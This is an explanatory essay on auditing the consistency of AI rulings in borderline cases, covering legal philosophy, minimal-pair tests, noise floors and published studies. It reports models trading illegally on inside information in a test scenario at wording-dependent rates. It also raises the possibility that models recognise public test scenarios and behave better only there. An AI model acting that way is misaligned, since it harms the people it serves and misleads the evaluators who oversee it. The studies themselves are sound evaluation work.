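# Auditing whether an AI system treats like borderline cases alike

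## What is a borderline case, and what is it to treat two alike?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and companies now use these models to make decisions under written rules, such as whether a message breaks a content policy or a customer gets a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends AI agents (models that carry out a job with some independence) for work that involves "nuanced judgment, exceptions, or context-sensitive decisions", such as refund approval in customer service. Many of these rules use words that nobody has precisely defined. For example, Anthropic wants its Claude models to avoid actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful", in the words of a summary of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how the models should behave.

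Words like these can be read in good faith in several ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model told to "minimize harm" could count only physical harm or could include emotional and reputational harm, and it might switch between the two readings unpredictably. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 ran an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. The model locked a couple inside to protect them from a virus outbreak. When told that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that longer confinement risked more harm than good. Asimov's text leaves open how to weigh the risk of infection against the harm of confinement, so it is hard to say which of the two decisions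 broke the law.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model applies such a rule correctly will repeatedly find cases in which nobody can show which decision is correct. The auditor can at least check whether the model makes the same decision in cases that are alike in everything that matters, and whether a name, a spelling mistake or a turn of phrase can change its decision.

### Vehicles in the park

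The standard illustration of an unsettled rule comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate by rules unless general words had some standard instance about which no one has doubts. Around this core of settled meaning lies what he called "a penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Someone has to decide whether the word covers such a case and take responsibility for the decision, because logic yields a conclusion only after somebody has given the word a meaning.

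Tighter definitions do not reliably solve the problem of borderline cases. Hart considered a judge who picks out three features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, it can carry a person, it propels itself) and treats them as the test of a vehicle in every rule. That judge must count an electric toy car as a vehicle and exclude a bicycle, regardless of the rule's purpose. Adding exceptions causes similar problems. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, uses the example of an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim to point out that each added definition or exception introduces words that need definitions and exceptions of their own. He expects this to get much worse when rules concern abstractions like helpfulness, as rules for AI systems tend to, rather than concrete things like vehicles.

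A rule's words have open texture when they leave some cases unsettled however carefully one reads the rule. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term, and Hart brought it into law. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, argues that no rule for complicated real situations can avoid open texture, and that lawmakers often choose vague language deliberately, to leave discretion to the people handling each case.

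Even a case in the core of a rule can become uncertain once we consider the rule's purpose. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts the legal theorist Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, which imagines a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

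A borderline case is one where competent users of a rule could either apply the rule or decline to, without misunderstanding it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case still has a correct answer, hidden from everyone, but one can use this definition without taking a side.

### A late refund

Suppose a shop gives its model the rule "A late refund is granted where the customer had a reasonable excuse." When a customer who has missed the deadline writes in, the model reads the letter and grants or refuses the refund. That decision is the model's ruling. A customer who was unconscious in hospital for the whole refund period clearly had a reasonable excuse, while one who saw the deadline coming and didn't bother to write clearly had none. A customer who had flu for one week out of four and wrote nine days late falls somewhere between them.

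British tax law also uses the words "reasonable excuse", so it offers a real-world comparison. The UK government's guidance page *Reasonable excuses* gives examples that may count when someone files a tax return late: an unexpected stay in hospital, the death of a close relative shortly before the deadline, or a computer that failed during the online return. Finding the online system too difficult will not count, and neither will the lack of a reminder. But *CISR81070*, a guidance page for officers at the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, says that an excuse is not reasonable just because it seems to fit one of the categories, and that officers must look at the circumstances of each case.

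The leading decision is *Christine Perrin v HMRC* (2018), in which the Upper Tribunal, an appeal court for tax, held that an excuse must be genuine and also objectively reasonable, given the taxpayer's circumstances and attributes. In the central passages, reproduced in HMRC's *CH160950*, the tribunal called the decision on an excuse "a value judgment". If the lower tribunal found facts that the evidence can support, applied the correct legal test and came to a conclusion "within the range of reasonable conclusions", no higher court can interfere. This rule in effect allows for borderline cases, because two tribunals could rule opposite ways on the same facts and both decisions could survive an appeal.

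A rule's relevant considerations are the facts that count under it for or against applying it. For the refund rule, these include how severe the obstacle was, how long the customer waited after it was gone, and whether the customer gave the shop any notice. Surface cues are properties of the input that don't count under the rule, such as the customer's name and the letter's spelling and layout.

Other properties are contested. An apology doesn't make an illness worse or a delay shorter, so one reader will class it as a surface cue. Another will take it as weak evidence of good faith, which matters because an excuse has to be genuine. Readers also disagree about first-person narration. "I was in hospital" and "the customer was in hospital" report the same obstacle, but the first may come from somebody who was there.

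Spelling, too, is sometimes relevant. Under HMRC's *CH160900*, officers should consider referring a person who has difficulty communicating, for instance because English is not their first language, to an Extra Support Team. Poor English can therefore properly change how an officer handles a claim, even though it has no bearing on whether a hospital stay excused the delay. And if the customer's excuse is that they couldn't understand the refund terms, poor English is evidence that the excuse is true. Whether a property is a surface cue depends on both the rule and the excuse, so an auditor has to decide which properties are surface cues in the letters at hand before testing. In the refund letters below, the excuse is always something like illness, so spelling is a surface cue.

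### Like cases and like treatment

Licato imagines a guard robot that enforces a ban on vehicles in a neighbourhood park. When a gang arrives on mini-mopeds, the robot sends half of them away and ignores the rest, because its classifier rates some mopeds 50.01% likely to be vehicles and others 49.99%. Small differences in colour, noise or the look of the rider may have caused the different scores. The residents had asked for the rule because of noise, so a difference in noise could justify treating two mopeds differently, but a difference in colour could not. If colour decided the outcome, we can see that something went wrong without knowing whether a mini-moped is really a vehicle.

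To treat like cases alike is to give the same ruling on cases that are relevantly similar. The main difficulty is deciding which similarities are relevant. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, Thomsen's philosophical analysis of equality before the law, gives the example of a court that adds 25% to the prison sentence of every offender who has some property P. If P is premeditation, and premeditation merits a sentence a quarter longer, the court respects equality because it is treating unlike offenders differently. If P is having certain parents, the same practice violates equality. A court that ignores P and gives everyone the same sentence would be fair if P is parentage but unfair if P is premeditation. We therefore cannot tell from a table of sentences whether a court respects equality unless we know which properties ought to matter, and some critics have concluded that the maxim "treat like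 cases alike" is empty.

Thomsen considers three accounts of when two cases are alike. They might share the properties that give the court reasons to act, the reasons themselves, or the set of actions the court may permissibly take. Thomsen prefers the last. Two cases can differ in their facts and still call for the same treatment, and it would be odd if equality then required the court to treat them differently. This account suits borderline cases well because the set can contain more than one action. For the customer with flu, it contains both granting and refusing.

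This account, however, can count cases as alike even when they differ in relevant ways. A grave illness followed by a long delay and a mild illness followed by a short one could both be borderline. Both cases would then have the same permissible rulings, so a model that granted one refund and refused the other would have broken the maxim. Few people would call that a fault without knowing more. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing pairs of letters that agree on every relevant consideration. Such letters also agree on the reasons, and therefore on the permissible rulings, so they are alike on all three accounts. The safest test material is therefore the minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the property under test, such as one refund letter in two spellings.

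Under Thomsen's final definition, a court treats two cases alike when it takes the same action in both and the action does not require it to distinguish them by a property they do not share. An earlier definition also required the action to be the right one, but Thomsen dropped that condition because a court can punish everybody too harshly and still punish them equally.

### Three failures

Suppose two customers spent the same two weeks in hospital and wrote to ask for a refund three days after they came out. Their letters differ only in the surname, but the model grants one refund and refuses the other. This is the clearest breach of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike.

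A model that refuses everyone never commits that fault, and it would pass any test made up only of irrelevant edits. It fails by giving the same ruling on unlike cases, so the customer in intensive care would get the same answer as the one who could not be bothered. Hart held that "treat like cases alike" needs the addition "and treat different cases differently", and Thomsen accommodates the addition as part of a wider principle of equality. An auditor needs the addition too, because some edits ought to change the ruling, and a model whose ruling no edit can change is not applying the rule.

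A decision-maker can also reach the right ruling for an irrelevant reason. Thomsen mentions a judge whose racial prejudice clouds her application of a racially neutral law, perhaps without her noticing. Some of her sentences will be the same ones an unprejudiced judge would have passed. The table gives an invented parallel in which one model bases its rulings on the severity of the obstacle and another on the spelling.

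| Invented letter | Spelling | Model that rules by severity | Model that rules by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hospital stay | Clean | Grant | Grant |
| House fire | Clean | Grant | Grant |
| Did not feel like writing | Poor | Refuse | Refuse |
| Preferred to go shopping | Poor | Refuse | Refuse |
| Long hospital stay | Poor | Grant | Refuse |

The two models give the same correct ruling on each of the first four letters, so anyone who scored them on those letters would give both full marks. They differ on the last letter, but only an auditor who already suspected that spelling mattered would have thought to write it, and there are far more possible cues than anyone can list. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle the matter, because its explanation is also output and may not match what produced the ruling. The difference is even harder to detect in a borderline case, because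 either ruling is permissible and so neither looks like a mistake.

### From text to ruling

Evidence can also come from inside the model. A language model splits a letter into words and pieces of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position using the lists at earlier positions, so the numbers at "hospital" can reflect the "not" a few words before it. The list at a given layer and word position is called an activation. The model uses the last activation to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. If "grant" is more likely than "refuse", and the model writes its most likely word, the ruling is to grant. Many current models write out some reasoning before they rule, and each word they write becomes part of the input for the next.

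Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Two are enough for a picture, and all the figures that follow are invented. Say that a letter about a long hospital stay, with poor spelling, produces the activation (4, 2). Neither number means anything by itself. Researchers look instead for a *direction*, a line in the space of activations along which some property of the input varies. Let severity vary along (0.6, 0.8) and misspelling along (0.8, −0.6). To read an activation along a direction, multiply the matching coordinates and add:

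- severity: 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4
- misspelling: 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2

With clean spelling the same letter would give (2.4, 3.2), which reads 4 for severity and 0 for misspelling.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The auditor collects letters whose spelling quality is known, records the activations, and trains the probe to find the direction that best separates well-spelled letters from poorly spelled ones. The auditor has to name the property before training a probe, but not before training a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set. Each learned direction is a *feature*, and it tends to be active for one kind of content. In the two-number picture, the autoencoder would rebuild (4, 2) as 4 times the severity direction plus 2 times the misspelling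 direction. Researchers name the features by reading the texts on which each is most active, and they can guess wrong.

Reading a property off an activation does not show that the ruling depends on it. An auditor can test for dependence with an *internal intervention*, which means changing the activation while the model is running and letting the remaining layers continue from the changed numbers. Subtracting 2 times the misspelling direction from (4, 2) gives (2.4, 3.2), which is exactly the activation for the cleanly spelled letter, even though the model's input is still the misspelled one.

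Suppose the later layers of one model subtract misspelling from severity and grant the refund if the result is 3 or more. A poorly spelled letter with severity 4 and misspelling 2 scores 2, so the model refuses the refund. When the intervention sets misspelling to 0, the letter scores 4 and the model grants the refund. A second model uses severity alone, so it scores the letter 4 and grants the refund with or without the intervention. A probe would detect misspelling equally well in both models, and only the intervention would show that the first model uses it to decide.

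Suppose the first model instead judges a more serious illness, with a severity of 6. The poorly spelled letter scores 4, the clean one scores 6, and the model grants both refunds. The spelling mistakes lower the score by two points, but both rulings are the same. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities might notice that a refund was less likely for the poorly spelled letter. An auditor who sees only the rulings would not discover the penalty until the same mistakes led the model to refuse a customer with a slightly weaker excuse.

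## Does a borderline case have a correct ruling that anyone could check?

Suppose the model has refused a refund to the customer who had flu for one week out of four and wrote nine days late. Was the refusal correct? Philosophers hold four main views about cases like this. All four imply that an auditor cannot confirm the ruling by comparing the letter with the rule, but they differ on why.

### Four views of the flu case

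Hart thought that the words of a rule don't settle a borderline case, so whoever applies the rule has discretion. On his view, a critic can call the refusal unkind or bad for business but can't show that it misapplied the words "reasonable excuse". An auditor who agrees with Hart can still check whether the rule left the case open, since a model has no discretion to refuse the customer in intensive care, who clearly has a reasonable excuse.

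The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this picture. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he discussed *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case about a young man who had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance, partly on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that judges in hard cases must look for the ruling that follows from the best justification of the law as a whole, and that a right answer nearly always exists even if lawyers never agree on it. To check the flu ruling this way, an auditor would need to work out which principles best explain the shop's other terms, its past refunds and the consumer law around them. Another auditor could do the same work just as carefully and reach the opposite answer, and no further test would decide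 between them. Dworkin thought ties between answers would be rare because a developed legal system contains so much material to justify. A shop with one page of refund terms has far less, so ties may be common.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson in *Vagueness* (1994), hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, if only the flu customer's delay varies, there is a last day on which the excuse is reasonable. Williamson argued that a word's boundaries depend on the overall pattern of how people use it, which is too complicated for anyone to survey. If the last day is the ninth, an auditor who calls a nine-day delay reasonable happens to be right. But if people had used "reasonable" a little differently, the last day would have been the eighth, and the auditor would probably still have called nine days reasonable and been wrong. Williamson argued that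 a belief with so little margin for error is not knowledge.

Stewart Shapiro, in *Vagueness in Context* (2006), holds instead that people who fully understand a word can decide a borderline case either way without misusing it. On this view, the auditor cannot find a single correct ruling on the flu excuse because both rulings are acceptable, much as the Upper Tribunal allowed for a range of reasonable conclusions. Shapiro's view is compatible with Hart's, since Hart was writing about who has the authority to decide and Shapiro about what it takes to understand a word.

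What an auditor can learn depends on which of them is right. If Dworkin is right, studying the shop's earlier decisions can bring the auditor closer to the correct ruling. If Williamson is right, more study won't help near the boundary. If Hart or Shapiro is right, there is no correct ruling to find, but the shop can settle the matter for future customers by amending the rule. They would also disagree about a model that grants one of two identical letters and refuses the other. Dworkin and Williamson would say one of those rulings must be wrong, though nobody can say which, while Shapiro would say each is acceptable taken by itself.

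### Fifty-six rules and five judges

He et al. tried to measure how much the rules written for AI systems leave open to interpretation. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and tested them on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations of medium length. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families read the user's message, the AI's reply and one rule, then answered yes or no to whether the reply complied. To save computation, the models judged all 56 rules on only 1,000 of the conversations and used the full 5,000 for the five rules they disagreed on most.

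For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One rule was for the AI to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other was for it to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and to protection against discrimination.

These figures may overstate how vague the original rules were in use. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model had to choose which of two replies *most* supported freedom or equality. He et al. turned each such instruction into a requirement that a single reply either meets or fails, and applied it to everyday chats. If a reply must "clearly recognize" a right to equality, a judge who accepts silence will pass a reply about a spreadsheet formula, while a judge who wants an explicit statement will fail it. The two will disagree about nearly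 every conversation.

Counting dissent treats a 4–1 split like a 3–2 split, so the study also uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a group divides. If a share p of the judges say yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of the judges' votes is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they divide equally. A 4–1 split gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72, and a 3–2 split gives 0.97. A rule's score is its average over all the conversations, so a rule would score 0.36 if the judges agreed on half of them and split 4–1 on the rest.

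He and colleagues tried two ways of lowering the score, both borrowed from American law. In one, they told all five models to read the rule by the same method. The twelve methods they tried included keeping to the plain meaning of the words, reading the rule in light of its purpose, and treating any list in it as complete. On the five most divisive rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when given no method. But the benefit varied a lot. Most methods helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only one of the twelve did more good than harm, on the study's measure, for the rule about humanity's benefit.

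The other approach was to rewrite the rule. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each reply twelve times, once by each method. A smaller model then learned by trial and error to reword the rule so that the twelve answers agreed, with a penalty for straying from the original text. The table gives the average entropy for the best rewordings on the 5,000 conversations, which were not used in training.

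| The reply must… | Original rule | Reworded rule |
|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Entropy fell by 72% to 95%. Seven people compared the old and new texts, and for each of these rewordings, most saw no substantial change of meaning. But the meaning of the torture rule did change. It is hard to argue that a soup recipe opposes torture, as the old version asked, but a soup recipe complies with the new version, which says only that a reply must not "promote or condone" torture. The new wording allows replies that don't mention torture, and the people who wrote the rule might have chosen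 to disallow them.

A simpler method, which just prompted a model for clearer versions of the rules, strayed much further from their original meaning. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply meets that demand, but it has little to do with the original rule.

We should also be careful about treating one model using twelve methods as a substitute for twelve judges. The equality rule divided the panel of five in more than 85% of conversations, yet it was the steadiest of all 56 rules when Qwen applied it using twelve methods. A model will be steady whether it always accepts silence or never does. He and colleagues leave testing reworded rules with several different judges to future work.

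### Disagreement about a developer's specification

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, is far more detailed than 56 one-line rules. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps in it by finding requests that models answer differently. They had models write more than 300,000 requests that each put two values in conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising their company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four developers answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. More than 70,000 requests produced large differences across most of the models.

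Three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against the full specification. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.42. Differences in strictness explain only part of the disagreement. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers as problematic and o3 flagged 35.5%, a difference of 12.6 points, but the two disagreed about 32.5% of the answers.

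The judges disagreed about what accuracy requires in one of these answers. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude faulted it for leaving out established science. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification rather than to judges overlooking something. They had designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often the judges would disagree on ordinary requests.

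### Do people agree more often?

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), people often disagreed about which of two AI answers better fitted a list of principles. They could choose either answer or say that both were similar. Each person's choice matched the most common choice among the others 73% of the time for medical principles but only 52% of the time for financial ones.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) paid three people to judge 60 answers against statements from OpenAI's specification. Cohen's kappa, a version of the same measure for two judges, ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, which is hardly better than chance. These values overstate the disagreement, because most of the answers complied, and kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented example, two people each pass 90% of answers. They would agree on 82% by chance, so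 if they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show whether the judge thought the other answer was defensible. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), clinicians checked a panel of models' verdicts on matching patients to clinical trials and could answer "ambiguous". Whenever they did, they accepted the panel's reading as defensible in their written reasons. The agreement rate is 81.3% if an ambiguous case counts as half an agreement and 96.9% if it counts as a whole one. These rates imply that the clinicians called about 31% of the cases they checked ambiguous and rejected the panel's verdict outright in only about 3%. We would expect this pattern if competent judges may go either way.

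### What else can split the judges

*Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract of the 56-rule study, treats disagreement between judges as an indication that a rule is ambiguous. It is only an indication, because error alone can produce the same figures. If every case were clear and each of five judges independently got 13% of them wrong, all five would agree on only about half of the cases (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), which is enough disagreement to put a rule on the list of 20. Error is a much less likely explanation for the 85% disagreement recorded for the equality rule, because each judge would have to be wrong nearly a third of the time.

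Model judges sometimes err on questions that people mostly agree about. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed 90% of the time on whether an AI's reply was too flattering, though they compared only 20 replies. Three recent models agreed with the people much less often. So if an auditor's panel of models splits over flattery, the requirement may still be clear enough to people.

Human judges can also choose an answer that the relevant principles count against. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, took datasets in which people had chosen the better of two AI answers, and had GPT-4o judge which answer, if either, each of 21 principles favoured. Sometimes the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer, which left the choice to the annotator. Where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people picked the other answer in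 28.9% of cases in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, but some of it may arise because they chose the principles after the annotators had made their choices, and because GPT-4o may have misapplied them.

Agreement among judges can mislead too. OpenAI's specification told models facing a dangerous situation to give a disclaimer and generic safety advice. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a user whose friend lay unconscious beside a pool, with an ambulance on its way and nobody else there who knew CPR. Three models gave step-by-step instructions, and every model judge ruled that they had broken the rule. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges applied the rule's narrow wording against its spirit. The case resembles Fuller's truck on a pedestal, where a rule's words conflict with its purpose, but that conflict isn't visible from the unanimous verdict.

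No amount of disagreement could show that a case has no right answer, because Dworkin and Williamson both expect people to disagree about cases that have one. But an auditor can read the judges' reasons, as Zhang and colleagues did. Suppose one judge refuses the flu customer because three healthy weeks were enough time to write, and another grants the refund because the flu came in the last week, when most people would have written. Both are sensible readings of "reasonable excuse", so the disagreement is good evidence that the case is borderline. If the first judge had refused because it misread nine days as nineteen, the disagreement would be evidence only of a mistake.

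## Do rulings change when only irrelevant wording changes?

To test whether spelling affects a model's rulings, an auditor can take a set of refund letters, add spelling mistakes to a copy of each, and compare the model's rulings on the two versions. Each letter and its misspelled copy form a minimal pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs on which the rulings differ. Researchers have tested employers in a similar way, with job applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

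### Counting flips

A single flip doesn't show that the spelling mattered, because a model can also give two different rulings on the same letter. Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose an unlikely one. Even at temperature zero, which should make a model repeat itself, its answers may vary. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran identical prompts in six batches of 300 and found that the rate of a given decision varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches, as much at low temperatures as at high ones. Changing the temperature had a far larger effect. One model, DeepSeek V3.1, broke the law in 5% of trials at temperature zero and 53% at 0.6, so an auditor should test at the setting the shop uses.

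The auditor also needs to measure the noise floor, which is how often the model gives different rulings when it reads the same letter twice. Suppose that in a hypothetical audit this happens with 8% of letters, averaged over the clean and misspelled versions, while rulings differ on 24% of the pairs that vary only in spelling. The auditor can attribute the 16-point difference to spelling. The direction of the changes matters too. If nearly all of them go from grant to refuse when misspellings are added, the misspellings count against customers. An even split would mean that they help some customers and hurt others.

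It is important to measure the noise floor on both versions. Suppose the model grants one clean letter 90% of the time and its misspelled copy 60% of the time (also invented figures). Two readings of the clean letter disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and two readings of the misspelled one 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. One reading of each disagrees 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. An auditor who used only the misspelled letter's floor would conclude that the mistakes had no effect, since 42% is less than 48%. The average of the two floors is 33%, which leaves an excess of 9 points. For any two grant rates p and q, the excess over the average floor is

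p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

A sizeable penalty can therefore produce only a small excess. If spelling mistakes lowered every customer's chance of a refund by 10 points, the excess would be 1 point. An auditor who can sample each letter many times should compare the grant rates directly.

### Small edits and full rewrites

The largest study discussed here is *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). It used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. One model edited the posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) gave verdicts on the original and edited versions. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. These edits removed an inessential sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added a remark such as "The weather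 that day was unusually warm for the season".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the flip rate after surface edits largely within the noise floor, which they put at 4% to 13% depending on the model. But their noise floor is the share of dilemmas on which three runs were not unanimous, while their flip rate compares one run on the edited post with the majority verdict on the original. When a model wavers between two verdicts, the second method finds a difference only a third to two-thirds as often as the first. Measured the second way, the average noise floor would fall from 8.3% to between 2.8% and 5.5%, so the surface edits probably did change a few verdicts.

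Rewrites that the study classes as shifts in point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any estimate of the noise. According to the paper's abstract, 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdicts under surface edits but flipped under these rewrites. However, one of the two rewrites stayed in the first person. It removed references to Reddit and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with "Am I at fault?", and the models chose from a different set of answer labels. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the effect may therefore come from changing the forum's vocabulary and the answer labels rather than the narrator's point of view.

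The flips were roughly twice as likely in dilemmas where a model's rulings already varied between runs. An average over mostly easy cases can therefore make a model look more consistent than it is on borderline cases, where the rule doesn't settle the answer.

Requiring the models to explain themselves before giving a verdict, instead of afterwards, also changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 7.5% for surface edits, because the researchers chose these posts to include equal numbers of four verdicts. In the full collection, the most common verdict, that the other person was at fault, was also the most stable.

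Libert and colleagues tested which kinds of wording matter. They used a scenario by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which a model works as a trading agent and can illegally trade on inside information. They made nine classes of edit to the scenario that left the decision and its trade-offs the same. Some changed only the name of the AI, its manager, the company or the stock, and others changed the formatting, the names of the software tools or the wording of the messages. The last two classes combined several of these changes. They sampled each version 300 times with each of seven models.

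Four of the models sometimes traded illegally, and how often depended heavily on the version of the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% with some company names to 88.7% in other versions. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 percentage points for Mistral Small, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of a rate from 300 samples is at most about 3 points.

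Libert and colleagues compared the classes using Cramér's V, which is 0 when the version makes no difference to the outcome and 1 when the version completely determines it. V was between 0.11 and 0.16 for the names of the stock, the tools, the AI and the manager, between 0.20 and 0.25 for the company name and the formatting, and above 0.53 for wording. Edits that changed more text tended to affect the decision more. Longer rewrites are also the most likely to alter the meaning by accident, so the smaller effects found for names are easier to trust.

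*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looks at contradictions in what models write as well as in their verdicts. Three small open models each answered three versions of a moral question from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as deontology, which judges actions by rules. Other AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. A pair would count as a contradiction if, for example, one answer implied that lying is always forbidden and the other that it is sometimes permitted. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

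The 78% is not comparable with a flip rate. The three questions shared a scenario but raised slightly different moral tensions, so a consistent judge may answer them differently. Each answer also came from a different question, so the 78% includes any contradictions the model would have produced by answering the same question twice.

### Adding an unrelated experience

An auditor can also leave the case unchanged and put irrelevant material before it. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The prompt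 contained one of these texts, then the word "Later" and a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them.

The researchers read the models' probabilities, so they could detect changes too small to flip a ruling. In cases with a clearly preferable action, unpleasant texts lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing that action by more than 30 percentage points on average. This was the largest effect in the study, but most of it had little to do with unpleasantness. Pleasant and neutral texts also lowered the probability, and the largest drop in any model relative to a neutral text was just over 10 points. An auditor who adds a sad story to a refund letter should likewise add a dull story of the same length to another copy as a control, to separate the effect of sadness from the effect of extra text.

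Images had much weaker effects, less than 2 points. The texts had no significant effect on GPT-4.1 when it judged other people's behaviour. The other three model families were tested in small versions, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, so we can't assume that a large current model would react as strongly as Llama did.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made some of them more sensitive to it. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B once reasoned that a bad experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and that this might influence the user's decision. It seems to have been predicting what a person in that mood would do, although it was asked which action to choose. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties,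 but they acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective.

### Has the model seen the test before?

In the insider-trading experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally in the 27,000 trials with edited versions, so their flip rate was zero. They may recognise insider trading as wrong however it is described, or, as Libert and colleagues point out, they may have learned to recognise this scenario and refuse, since it was already public. All of the edits kept the structure of the original story, so the results fit either explanation. A model that recognises a test may behave less consistently on a similar case in real work.

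For their main study, Libert and colleagues wrote three new scenarios. In the first, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent for a financial service must decide whether to answer a question about data policies or just link to the policy. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness, sampling each combination 100 times.

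To remove noise, the study calculates the variance of the five paraphrases' rates and subtracts p(1 − p)/n, the variance expected from chance alone with n samples per paraphrase and an average rate of p. For example, hypothetical rates of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% have a variance of 0.00625. With 100 samples per paraphrase, chance accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The remaining 0.00375 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points between paraphrases.

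The real differences were often far larger. Eight of the nine models had at least one scenario and level of seriousness at which two paraphrases gave rates more than 50 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 99 points, almost always taking an action under one wording and almost never under another. These gaps are the worst for each model, so they don't describe a typical paraphrase, but they show that steady behaviour in a well-known scenario is weak evidence of steady behaviour in new ones. An auditor of the refund rule should therefore write new letters rather than borrow published examples.

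### Dogs, parrots and the purpose of a rule

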